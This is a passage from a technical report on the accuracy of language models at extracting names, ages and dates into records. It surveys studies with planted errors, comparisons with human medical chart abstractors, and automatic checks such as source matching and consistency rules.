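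However, the models had little text to search, and they had much more trouble finding the right figure than accepting an unfamiliar one. In the main experiment, with unaltered figures, Du and Tang got 99.5% accuracy when they supplied only the facts needed, about 14 words on average. When a keyword search supplied passages from the filing instead, accuracy fell to 47.2%. The search missed a necessary fact in 17.6% of cases, and the models often declined to answer.

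Tighidet and colleagues took longer texts, articles on famous subjects such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. They then asked nine models the same questions about the real and invented versions. On questions whose answers were stated outright in the text and changed with the edit, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for six of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model overall, it was 3.1 points, which could be due to chance.

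At most 1% of the wrong answers to these questions matched the value in the real article, so the models were almost never giving an answer they remembered. Unfamiliar details seem to make models read less reliably for some other reason, which the researchers don't know. Texts that mixed real and invented details were harder still. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced.

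The effect of a model's beliefs also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model believed about a question, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with that belief. Disagreement made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence. When it had to interpret the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its beliefs, even though the prompt told it to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that matched its beliefs. This suggests that a model's expectations are unlikely to change an age it copies from "Maria, 74", but more likely to change one it has to work out from "two years older than her sister".

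The same problem can affect the scoring. Sun and colleagues describe an answer that correctly repeated a passage's absurd advice on toothache, including polishing the tooth with sandpaper. GPT-4o, the judge model, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Testers who put false values into a text should therefore use an ordinary program wherever possible to compare the output with those values.

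### Rare names and long numbers

A model may not recognise an unusual name as a person's name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports tests with names such as Canad, Versache and Beggiato. Models found nearly all ordinary names, but the best of them, GPT-5-mini, found only 82% of the unusual ones. GPT-5's detection rate was about 40 percentage points lower for unusual names than for ordinary ones. The researchers chose names that models often mistake for something else, so these figures understate how well models recognise rare surnames in general. A model filling in a housing register could leave out a resident whose name it didn't recognise.

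Models also correct spellings that they should copy. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), where models read images of historical documents from Uruguay, Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelt "avejas" (bees) but left the misspelt "permamentes" (permanent) unchanged. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) gives an example from early modern English in which a model modernised the spelling of a name despite a prompt to preserve names. Neither source gives a rate for such changes, but inconsistent correction is a good reason to test several unusual spellings.

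Models seem to copy short numbers more reliably than long ones. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often models miscopied a number from a maths problem, with 100 answers per model at each of three number sizes. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, made no copying errors at the smallest size, two at the middle size and four at the largest. GPT-4o made none in 300 answers, though by the rule of three its error rate could be as high as 1%.

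Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to copy lists of 28-digit numbers into a computer program. With 100 numbers, 41% of 2,200 runs were complete and correct, and gpt-oss-120b succeeded every time. None of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers succeeded. About half of these contained none of the numbers, and the best run with 500 numbers included 271. A program with missing numbers can still run without an error message. The scoring checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the output, so it would have missed numbers copied in the wrong order.

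None of these studies gives an error rate for names and ages in short notices. A team can measure this rate by making the same kind of edit in a few hundred of its own notices, chosen at random.

### Planting errors in a finished record

Many teams have a second model check the records, and they need to know how many wrong values it misses. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*. Their data came from a *scoping review* (a broad survey of the research on a topic) of health goals in urban planning. One of the researchers had extracted details from each source into a table by hand.

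They first asked the model to compare the entries for ten sources with the original documents. It described the entries as accurate and suggested some small changes. The researchers then planted 39 errors and asked again, with a prompt that put more emphasis on careful comparison:

| Planted error | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong type of policy goal | 7 | 0 |
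| Contents of columns swapped | 8 | 0 |
| Contents of rows swapped | 10 | 0 |
| Random sentence inserted | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 2 |

The model approved nine of the ten false dates. It cited page numbers in support of the swapped entries, and for two of the three random sentences it missed, it named a page where the sentence supposedly appeared. Page numbers were therefore not a reliable sign of careful checking. Because the model approved both the correct table and the corrupted one, its approval was also almost no evidence that a table was correct.

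The task was demanding because the model received five documents at once, with a table of many columns and two sets of instructions. Stewart-Evans and colleagues say they chose a simple approach and didn't try to get the best possible performance. A prompt that asked about one field of one document might have caught more errors.

### Results with other models

Later experiments suggest that newer models catch more planted errors, but these experiments differ from the scoping-review test. The closest is by Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, who took true claims from fact-checking websites, changed the numbers and asked models to compare each claim with the evidence. These are the results with the simplest prompt:

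| Claim | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number with as many digits: caught | 90.6% | 89.2% | 96.7% |
| Different number, written in words: caught | 73.2% | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| Minus sign added to a percentage: caught | 47.1% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| Unaltered true claim: wrongly rejected | 20.0% | 23.8% | 17.3% |

In the last row, GPT-5 caught 89% of the random numbers but also rejected nearly a quarter of the true claims. A checker that rejected correct records at that rate would raise about 240 false alarms per 1,000 correct records. A test with planted errors therefore also needs unaltered records to measure false alarms.

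Other researchers have planted errors in scientific papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large caught only 12.1% of errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when asked to verify the content. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a reviewer built on GPT-5.5 caught 73% of general faults in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine-learning papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught 53% of numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 9% of citation errors. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones.

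High scores at finding errors in papers are weak evidence that a model can check records. A reviewer can sometimes spot an error in a paper from the paper alone, because it contradicts another sentence, but a wrong age in a record may look reasonable until someone compares it with the source text.

### Estimating the errors that remain

Planted errors can also show roughly how many real errors a checker has missed. Suppose a tester plants 40 errors in a set of records and keeps a list of them. The checker finds 30 of the planted errors and 12 real ones. It found three quarters of the planted errors, so if it also found three quarters of the real ones, the total number of real errors is

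12 / (30/40) = 16

Four real errors remain. If the set contains 1,000 records and no record has more than one real error, about 1.6% of the records were wrong before the check and 0.4% will still be wrong after someone corrects the errors found.

The estimate is rough. A checker that finds 30 of 40 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 59% to 87%, at 95% confidence. That range alone means that between two and eight real errors may remain, and chance also affects how many real errors the checker finds. The 12 must be confirmed errors, so a person has to compare each flagged value with the source text and discard the false alarms.

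A report of no errors is stronger evidence when the checker has a higher detection rate. A checker that catches 75% of errors would miss all three of three real errors only 1.6% of the time, so if it finds none, there are probably no more than two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 2 of the 39 errors in the scoping-review test. A checker with that detection rate would miss all 56 of 56 real errors about 5% of the time, so it could report no errors even when there are dozens.

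### When real errors are harder to find

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. Swaps strain this assumption because the wrong value does appear in the source text. Suppose a checker catches about 90% of inventions but only 10% of swaps, and the tester plants mostly inventions:

| Kind of error | Planted | Planted and found | Real | Real and found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
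| Invention | 32 | 29 | 10 | 9 |
| Swap | 8 | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 40 | 12 |

The checker again finds 30 of 40 planted errors and 12 real ones, and the tester again concludes that four real errors remain, but 28 do. Calculating separately for each kind gives about 10 inventions and 24 swaps in total, which is much closer. But the estimate for swaps depends on the only planted swap the checker found. The tester should plant many more swaps, even if inventions are easier to produce.

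Detection rates also vary within one kind of error, depending on how subtle the alteration is. A tester who changes 47 to 470 will get a higher detection rate than one who changes it to 41, which is also Marta's age. Real errors tend to occur in difficult texts, such as a notice with several similar names, while a program that plants errors at random will put most of them in easy texts. If the checker is also less accurate on the difficult texts, it will miss a larger share of the real errors than of the planted ones, and the estimate of how many errors remain will be too low.

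Some researchers filter planted errors to make them more realistic. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, GPT-4o checks whether each planted error suits its context. Five experts then review those that pass, and the researchers limit the number of errors in each document. In *FinVerBench* (2026), which covers financial statements, 119 of the 1,942 planted errors were in figures that the formatted statement didn't show. The researchers excluded these from the scores because no reader could have found them.

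A team can also plant copies of errors its system has made, such as the dropped "jr" that OpenSanctions' reviewers kept finding. These are more realistic than random changes, but they include only errors that somebody noticed, so the kinds that reviewers usually miss will be rare among them.

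## Comparisons with human extraction in medicine

Tests with planted errors measure how well a checker finds invented mistakes. Medicine has more evidence about real ones, because hospitals and researchers have long paid people, called *abstractors*, to read patients' charts and fill in fields such as the date of diagnosis or the drugs given. Models now do this job, so researchers can give a model the same charts and compare the results.

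### Two readers and a model

In *duplicate abstraction*, two people fill in the same fields from the same chart without seeing each other's answers. Researchers may then score the model against the answers the two people agree on after settling their disagreements, or they may use one person's answers as the reference and score both the other person and the model against them.

Scoring against a single reader seems unfair to the model, because it loses credit wherever that reader made a mistake. But the other reader loses credit there too. Suppose each reader gets a share h of the values wrong and the model gets a share m wrong. If errors are rare and seldom fall on the same value, the two readers disagree on about 2h of the values, and the model disagrees with a reader on about h + m. The difference is

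(h + m) − 2h = m − h

If human readers get 2% of values wrong and a model gets 4% wrong, two readers will disagree on about 4% of values, and the model and a reader will disagree on about 6%. The difference between these disagreement rates is two percentage points, the same as the difference between the model's error rate and the readers', so researchers can measure how much worse the model is without establishing the correct values.

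The calculation fails when errors coincide. If both readers record the same misleading date from the top of a letter, they agree and the error stays hidden. If the model and the reference reader record it but the other reader doesn't, the model looks more accurate than it is.

Answers that readers agree on are usually more accurate than a single reader's, but readers can make the same mistake. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the plan for a study of prostate scans, adds a useful step in which reviewers attribute every discrepancy to ambiguity in the source, annotator error or extraction error. Only extraction errors count against the model. Ambiguity in the source limits the accuracy that any method could reach.

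### A large gap in a heart registry

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) compared two Claude models with certified abstractors on a US heart registry. The main test had 232 questions about 25 patients. Two abstractors answered independently, before anyone looked at the models' output, and agreed on about 98% of questions. The models' answers matched the abstractors' agreed answers exactly in 87% of cases and partly in 2%. They were wrong in 9%, and the models declined to answer in 1%.

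Accuracy depended on the kind of question. These are averages for the 157 questions with at least 20 answers:

| Kind of question | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Was a drug given, or did an event occur? | 62 | 96.1% |
| Does the patient have a given condition? | 41 | 94.9% |
| Names, birth dates and other details to transcribe | 18 | 93.7% |
| Measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Questions that need clinical judgement | 22 | 76.6% |
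| When did an event happen? | 4 | 62.0% |

The models got the birth dates of all 25 patients right, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of 11%. They did much worse on some surnames, scoring 48% on a field that was apparently for the admitting doctor. Charts name many doctors, so the wrong surnames may well belong to other doctors in the same chart.

The time of arrival was right for only 5 of the 25 patients. The ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the ward may each record a different time, and the registry requires a particular one. The models were told to decline when unsure, but they gave an arrival time for every patient.

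Matheson and colleagues argue that these questions have definite answers because the abstractors agreed on 98% of them. But that figure covers all questions, including many easy ones that raise it. Nobody recorded how often the abstractors agreed on arrival times. Two of the researchers work for Carta Healthcare, whose abstractors supplied the human answers, and the other two advise it. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Claude Haiku 3.5, so today's best models may do better.

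### The VALID framework

Flatiron Health, an affiliate of the drug company Roche, turns the records of US cancer clinics into research data. Its staff proposed a set of quality checks called VALID, short for Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, describe its three parts:

- **Accuracy per variable.** Two abstractors read the same sample of charts, and Flatiron compares the model's score for each field with the human score.
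- **Verification checks.** A program searches the whole dataset for contradictions and implausible values, such as a treatment that starts before the diagnosis.
- **Replication.** Analysts repeat a study with the model's data and see whether they get the result already known from human-abstracted data or an outside source.

Each part can find errors that the others miss:

| Part | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
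|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per variable | A plausible but invented diagnosis date | An error confined to a small group of patients |
| Verification checks | A date nine days off that puts treatment before diagnosis | A wrong date that leaves events in a sensible order |
| Replication | Errors that together lengthen survival on one drug | Errors that cancel out or don't affect the chosen result |

*Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (Cohen, 2025) explains why Flatiron doesn't rely on field scores alone. A date field can score well even when errors of a few days put events in the wrong order. The score is also an average over all patients and drugs, so it can hide a problem with one drug. Small errors in several fields may also add up to a bias when a study combines those fields.

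In the housing notice, a verification check that requires a mother to be at least 12 years older than her son would catch the swap that makes Daniel 41, because Maria is only 47. It would miss a swap between Maria's age and her sister's. The check takes very little computation, so it can run on every record, whereas duplicate abstraction covers only the charts that two people have time to read.

### Results for prostate cancer

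Flatiron staff published two applications of the framework to prostate cancer in 2026. In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset*, Ward, Qian and colleagues used test sets of 349 to 500 patients to check a US dataset of 373,524. The model's F1 score was 2.10% below the abstractors' for the initial diagnosis and its date, and 2.11% below for the diagnosis of spread to other organs and its date. The gap was 0.52% for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment.

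These gaps are small, but chance could explain much of them or hide larger ones. If the model and the abstractors both score about 90% on 500 patients, the gap between them is uncertain by roughly three percentage points either way. The conference abstract also gives the gaps without the scores. A model that trails the abstractors by two points is a much better source of data if they score 98% than if they score 80%.

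*Extending the Validation of Accuracy ... Framework Globally*, the UK study by Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, covered 13,901 patients, with duplicate abstraction for 587. The model came within 2.6 percentage points of the abstractors on the date of diagnosis and within 2.3 on the date of spread. A date counted as correct if it was no more than 30 days out. That tolerance suits a study of survival in months, but it also lets many altered dates count as correct. For example, reading 3/4/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April makes the date 30 days too early, which could still pass.

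As a check, Lhoste and colleagues looked at surgery to remove the prostate, which doctors seldom perform once the cancer has spread. The surgery was recorded for 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis and 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later. If the model had often confused the two groups, these percentages would have been closer together. In the US data, they checked the share of patients who had more than one course of drug treatment while their advanced cancer still responded to hormone treatment. This share was 3.3% higher than in the human-abstracted data. Wrong dates for when the cancer stopped responding could explain the excess, but so could differences between the patients in the two datasets.

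The replication results were close:

| Measure | Model's data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US median survival, hormone-blocking drugs | 25.3 months | 24.4 months (abstractors) |
| US median survival, PARP inhibitors | 15.8 months | 15.9 months (abstractors) |
| UK median survival, hormone-blocking drugs | 44.8 months | 42.3 months (abstractors) |
| UK median survival, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 months | 37.0 months (abstractors) |
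| UK one-year survival, stage IV | 85.4% | 84.3% (national registry) |
| UK cancers already spread at diagnosis, 2021 | 18.6% | 16.4% (national registry) |

The registry comparisons are valuable because Flatiron's abstractors did not produce the registry, but the results are harder to interpret. If the model records a higher rate of cancer spread than the registry, it may have recorded spread that wasn't there, or Flatiron's clinics may see sicker patients than the country as a whole. Someone has to read the charts to tell which explanation is right.

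All the researchers in both studies work for Flatiron, which sells such data. In *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research*, a Flatiron article written partly for drug companies, Hankinson (2026) calls the US survival figures "clinically interchangeable". The figures support using the data for that kind of survival analysis, but they don't show that any one patient's diagnosis date is right, because a mix of dates that are too early and too late can leave the median unchanged.

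### When the reference is weaker

Few studies use such a careful reference, and a weaker one makes the scores harder to interpret. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*, used Qwen3 to extract four descriptions from children's surgical records. A medical informatics engineer checked 500 cases against the source text. The average scores were 99.6%, 99.2%, 98.9% and 93.4%.

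These percentages are average scores per extraction, not shares of correct values. An extraction with any false information scored zero, and an incomplete one got partial credit. A score of 99.6% could therefore mean that two of 500 extractions contained false information, or that 20 each left out a tenth of the information. No second person checked the engineer's judgements. Nobody extracted the information by hand either, so the study can't show whether a person would have done better or worse.

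Records that staff have filled in are a convenient reference but contain errors. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on German notes about men receiving radiotherapy for prostate cancer. For the ten patients in the test group, a medical physicist first checked the values staff had entered in the research database and corrected about 7.5% of them. The model's output matched the corrected reference in 83.8% of cases. It gave a different value in 8.6%, gave none where the reference had one in 2%, and gave a value where the reference had none in 5.5%.

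So the staff made about half as many errors as the model by this measure. The measure probably favours the staff, because the physicist started from their entries, and an arguable date was more likely to be kept if it was already in the database.

Blank fields in a reference can also cause correct values to be counted as errors. For 24 of the 90 patients used to develop the prompt, the reference had no date for a routine score of how well they coped with daily life. The model gave a date for each, and the scoring marked all 24 as mismatches. The researchers then checked the notes and found that 23 of the dates were there but the staff had left them out. The model had 14 of those 23 right.

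Dates were also difficult in the test group, where only five of ten diagnosis dates matched. One changed from August 2009 to January 2009, and another patient's came out as 1 January 1901, the placeholder for "not found". A program not written to handle this convention would treat it as a real date, which is a good reason to use `null` instead.

### An audit of the reference itself

Researchers can also test the reference values. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,923 reports of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. Doctors had written the reports with a template, so a rule-based program could extract most of the 14 fields by exact matching. The researchers accepted the program's values that fitted the schema and had two radiologists settle the 769 that didn't.

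To check the accepted values, they drew 400 fields at random, each from a different report, and compared them with labels that eight other radiologists had recorded independently. The values matched the labels in 399 fields, and in the other, the report showed that the radiologist was wrong. With no silent errors in 400 fields, the upper limit on the program's error rate is about 0.75%.

The limit matters because the study's scores are so close. The eight radiologists matched the reference on 99.5% of fields, as did the best language models. A combination that used the rules first, and a language model where the rules failed, reached 99.8%. If up to 0.75% of the reference values could be wrong, a difference of 0.3 points doesn't show who labels best. The combination also had an advantage, because most of the reference was output from the same rule-based program.

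The audit covered only reports in which every field had passed the rules, and these are likely to be the easier ones. Nobody reread the 399 matching fields, so an error that the program and a radiologist both made would have gone unnoticed. The audit also tested rules rather than a language model. The combined system's most common error came from the language model, which picked a definite value where the two radiologists had judged that the report didn't support one.

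### What "as good as a human" establishes

A model that matches human abstractors has about the same average error rate as those people on those fields and charts, but that rate may still be too high. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports models' scores alongside the agreement between human readers. For the reason a doctor had requested a tissue examination, the best model scored 0.48 and the readers' agreement was 0.47. Neither produced data that a researcher could safely use. For the size of tumour deposits in lymph nodes, the figures were 0.98 and 0.97.

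The result also depends on which person the model is compared with. In *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), two people and a model picked out the names of health studies from 199 abstracts. The model's F1 was 0.82 against the first person and 0.65 against the second, while the two people scored 0.69 against each other. The model therefore did better than the second person when the first was the reference, but slightly worse than the first person when the second was. The higher score may only mean that the model interpreted the task as the first person did.

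A model and a team of people can have the same error rate but do different amounts of damage. Suppose a study follows 10,000 cancer patients, 500 of them at a hospital whose letters print the referral date above the diagnosis date. A model records the referral date, which is two months too early, as the diagnosis date for all 500 and records the correct date for everyone else, an error rate of 5%. A team of abstractors makes the same mistake at the same rate, but its errors are scattered across all the hospitals.

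Suppose only this hospital uses a new drug. The model's data add two months to the apparent survival of everyone who took it. The abstractors' data add an average of three days to both groups, so the comparison between the drugs hardly changes.

Adding patients would not remove an error that the model repeats, though scattered errors tend to average out as a dataset grows. In the US data, the 95% interval for survival on hormone-blocking drugs ran from 24.9 to 25.8 months. That interval accounts for chance differences between patients but not for errors from a kind of letter that the model always misreads.

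People repeat errors too. *Real-world study of overall survival with palbociclib plus aromatase inhibitor* reports that Flatiron has about 1,500 abstractors, and an unclear sentence in their instructions could mislead most of them in the same way. A model's repeated error is at least easier to correct once found, because the team can change the prompt and process every chart again, while rereading the charts by hand could take years.

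Finding such an error requires separate scores for the groups where it might be concentrated. Estevez and colleagues recommend scores by demographic group. *Assessing bias in LLM extracted real world data*, by Mbah, Ho and colleagues, tests whether the model's data lead to the same conclusions about inequities in breast cancer care as human-abstracted data. Neither comparison would necessarily reveal the problem with the hospital's letters, because finding it would require comparing hospitals or letter templates.

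### When people review the model's answers

Many hospitals will use models to help abstractors rather than replace them. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) asked three doctors and a medical student to fill in fields for 20 patients each. Each participant searched the charts of ten patients unaided and, for the other ten, reviewed the output of MedGemma 3, an open medical model, with the supporting passage highlighted in the notes.

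| Method | Correct values | Median time per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 142 of 207 (68%) | 9.4 minutes |
| Person with model | 185 of 207 (89%) | 3.6 minutes |

The low score for people working alone is less surprising given the size of the charts. The typical patient had 279 notes, or roughly 400,000 characters, which is too much to read in nine minutes. Neuse and colleagues suggest that people stopped at the first plausible value or missed a mention. Assistance helped most with fields that required searching several notes.

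The model alone scored 69.3%, but this isn't comparable with the other two scores because it covers a different set of fields. It is the average accuracy across 12 fields, three of which count as zero because the model found no values for them. Its average accuracy on the other nine was about 92%. The reference values are also uncertain because they came from a single clinician.

The results don't establish that the reviewers corrected most of the model's errors, because Neuse and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final records, not how often a reviewer accepted a wrong suggestion. The reviewed records still had 22 wrong values out of 207. If the model's suggestions included 64 wrong values (31%), the reviewers let through about a third of them. If they included only 22, the reviewers could have accepted every suggestion without looking and got the same score.

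They identified one weakness in the review. When the model missed a value, the screen showed nothing to prompt the reviewer to look for it. A highlighted passage can also make a swapped value look well supported, as a highlight on "41" would for Daniel's wrong age. The highlight also doesn't show whether a later note contradicts the value.

In interviews for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinicians liked being able to jump to the source of a value, and one said this made it "easy to verify". They also expected a person would always have to double-check. One clinician described testing instructions on about five cases at a time, but the error rate could be as high as 45% even if all five come out right.

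Researchers could measure over-reliance directly by mixing known wrong suggestions with the real ones and giving the same charts to other reviewers without suggestions. If reviewers accept a wrong diagnosis date 30% of the time, and those without suggestions arrive at the same date 5% of the time, the suggestion accounts for the other 25 percentage points. The test should also delete some correct suggestions to measure how often reviewers find a value when none is suggested.

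## Tests of automatic checks on each record

Neuse and colleagues' reviewers took several minutes per patient even with a model's help, so a hospital with many thousands of records can have people check only some of them. A program can check every record and send the doubtful ones to a person. The table lists the main kinds of check, from most to least mechanical, and which of the four kinds of error each can stop.

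| Check | Alteration | Invention | Swap | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code copies the value | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A program looks for the value in the source text | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| A program looks for a label or name beside the value | Mostly | Mostly | Often | No |
| Ranges and rules between fields | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Lookup in an outside database | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Seldom |
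| A judge model reads the text and the record | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A second model extracts the same record | Mostly | Mostly | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Copying by ordinary code

One way to prevent a model from miscopying values is to design the system so that the model doesn't have to copy them. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew. In the first version, a language model wrote the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections.

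The developers then checked whether the value of each output field already existed in the log. More than half of the values did, including times, entry numbers, severity levels and the operator's own descriptions. Ordinary code now copies those values. The model makes only the decisions that need judgement, such as which section an entry belongs in, and returns each decision with the entry's number. The code uses that number to find the original entry and builds the record from it. If the model returns its own version of a copied value, the code ignores it and logs the difference, so the team can see how often the model would have changed a value.

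In tests on 15 synthetic logs, every copied field matched the source. This confirms that the code works, but it is little evidence of how copying would work on free text, because the logs already had separate fields for time and severity. In the housing notice, something has to find Maria's age before code can copy it.

The model can find a value by pointing to it instead of writing it. A program first lists the numbers in the notice in order: 47, 12, 3, 2026, 14 and 41. When prompted for Maria's age, the model returns "item 1", and the code copies 47. The model can't record 74, because it isn't on the list. But it can still choose the wrong item, such as item 6 for Daniel, or choose nothing for someone whose age is in the notice. Pointing may also replace one kind of error with another. A model that would have invented a birth date for Maria might instead choose the only date in the notice,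 the day she moved in.

To copy a name, a model must point to both its start and its end in the text, and it still loses a "Jr." if it ends the name too early. Pointing also fails when the text only implies a value, as in "two years older than her sister", because there are no characters to copy.

### Matching each value to the source text

If the model writes the values itself, a program can compare them with the text afterwards. The usual method is to add a field to the schema in which the model must quote the passage that supports each value. The program then makes two comparisons: does the passage occur in the source text, and does the value occur in the passage? (The model can instead give the passage's character positions, and the program cuts the passage out of the text.) For the errors in the housing notice, the results might look like this:

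| Wrong value | Passage quoted | Passage in notice? | Value in passage? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is 74 | "Maria Lindqvist-Okafor, 47" | Yes | No | Flagged |
| Maria is 74 | "Maria Lindqvist-Okafor, 74" | No | Yes | Flagged |
| Maria's birth date is 1978-06-12 | "born 12 June 1978" | No | Yes | Flagged |
| Daniel is 41 | "41" | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| Marta is 14 | "14" | Yes | Yes | Passed |
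| Daniel's name is "Daniel Okafor" | "Daniel Okafor" | Yes | Yes | Passed |

The program catches the altered age even if the model also alters its quotation from the notice. It misses the swapped ages and the shortened name because the notice contains those values.

The program must check both that the quotation appears in the source text and that the value appears in the quotation. If it checks only the quotation, it will accept a wrong age of 74 as long as the passage quoted beside it is genuine. If it skips the quotation and searches the whole text for the value, it will sometimes find an accidental match. If Maria's age came out as 12, it would match her house number. Accidental matches are common in long documents. If a report contains 60 of the 90 two-digit numbers, a wrong two-digit age chosen at random has about a two-in-three chance of passing.

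The program also has to normalise dates and similar values before it compares them. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe HALO, a checking system from their company, FlowX.AI. HALO gives an exact match the highest score and a near match a lower one. Accepting near matches prevents false alarms over spaces and punctuation, but it also lets through small alterations such as "Lindquist" for "Lindqvist". For ages, amounts and identity numbers, the program should accept only exact matches.

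A test of these checks should also compare values with the original document. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a system in which one model converts PDF files to text and another extracts the data from that text. If the first model misreads a digit, a value copied from the converted text will match that text but not the PDF.

The same system partly remedies omissions by asking the model again about every field left empty. This can recover a missing value, but not a missing "Jr.", because the name field isn't empty. The new answers must pass the same two-stage verification as the old ones, which is essential because asking again gives the model another chance to invent a value.

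It is less clear how many wrong values source matching catches in practice. Răduță and colleagues illustrate HALO with made-up figures for an imaginary insurer, and these can't establish a catch rate. A team can measure the rate on its own documents by planting errors and counting how many the check catches.

### Labels beside the value

To catch swaps, a program has to check what a value refers to. HALO looks for an amount near an expected label, such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:", and gives a lower score to amounts elsewhere in the document. A check like this might have caught some of the irrelevant figures in the Veterans Affairs contracts.

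In the housing notice, a person's name can serve as the label. A program could require each age to be the first number after the name. The first number after "Daniel Okafor Jr." is 14, so the program would reject 41.

The rule works only because the newsletter prints ages right after names. If the notice read "Daniel, whose aunt Marta is 41, is 14", the program would reject Daniel's correct age and accept his aunt's. Label checks therefore suit invoices and forms with a fixed layout. They are least reliable on varied prose, where a language model has the greatest advantage over hand-written rules.

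### Ranges and rules between fields

A program can also look for values that are implausible or contradict each other. For example, if a notice gives both an age and a birth date, the two must agree. If the newsletter had printed Maria's birth date, this rule would catch an age of 74. But it would miss her invented birth date, because that date fits her age. Plausible values that a model makes up to fill gaps will often pass such checks, so agreement between two fields is good evidence only if both values come from the text.

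Some rules catch errors that source matching misses. HALO checks that the items on an invoice add up to the total and that the invoice date comes before the due date. The items won't add up to the total if the model alters an amount or leaves out a line. But the check won't catch the error if the model swaps the amounts of two items, because the sum stays the same.

The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from all the others, so a program that recalculates it will detect a change to any single digit. It won't detect a card number copied from the wrong customer, because that number is also valid.

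In *A System for Name and Address Parsing with Large Language Models*, Tarannum, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) apply such rules to people's names and addresses. Claude Sonnet 4 splits each entry into 17 fields, and a program checks the result. For example, the state must be a valid abbreviation, and the ZIP code (the US postcode) must belong to that state. The program flags 02139 with California because that code is in Massachusetts. It can't determine which of the two fields is wrong, so it suggests changing the state or rechecking the code. It would not detect an error if the addresses of two Massachusetts residents were swapped.

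Tarannum and colleagues report that 99.8% of records were exactly right. That can't be true of whole records, because only 99.3% of the apartment and unit numbers were right. The 99.8% may be the share of records that passed the rules, since they call the other 0.2% "invalid". They don't separately report how many wrong values the rules caught.

Writing rules takes time, and a language model can do some of the work. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave models outputs already labelled right or wrong. The models wrote rules, as short programs, to tell the two apart, examined the cases the rules misjudged, and revised the rules over 20 rounds. None of the tasks involved extraction. In one, GPT-4.1 had to call software functions correctly. GPT-5.4's first rules for judging that output had an F1 score of 30.1, and its final rules scored 85.1 on the outputs used to develop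 them. On output from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the final rules scored 49.7, no better than the first rules did on the same output. A team that changes its extraction model should therefore test its rules again.

### Outside databases

A lookup can show that a value doesn't exist or doesn't fit. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) describes a system that extracts disasters from reports by the United Nations disaster-risk office and, to map them, looks up each place name in OpenStreetMap, a public map database. A lookup like this can also expose some errors, since a garbled name may return nothing. But a wrong name that belongs to a real place returns coordinates just as the right one would.

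A lookup can also introduce errors. *MuninAI* (2026) describes software that organises research papers. The software reads a paper's DOI, a standard identifier for publications, and fetches the title and other details from a registry. Sometimes the program that reads the PDF picks up the DOI of a work in the reference list. The registry then returns accurate details of the cited work, and the resulting record mixes data from both papers.

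The developers added a check that compares titles. The software divides the number of different words that the two titles share by the number of different words that appear in either. "Copying Errors in Language Models" and "Copying Errors in Large Language Models" share five words out of six, which gives 0.83. Two unrelated titles would score close to zero. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the software keeps the details from the PDF, discards the registry's and stores the conflicting title so that people can trace the error later.

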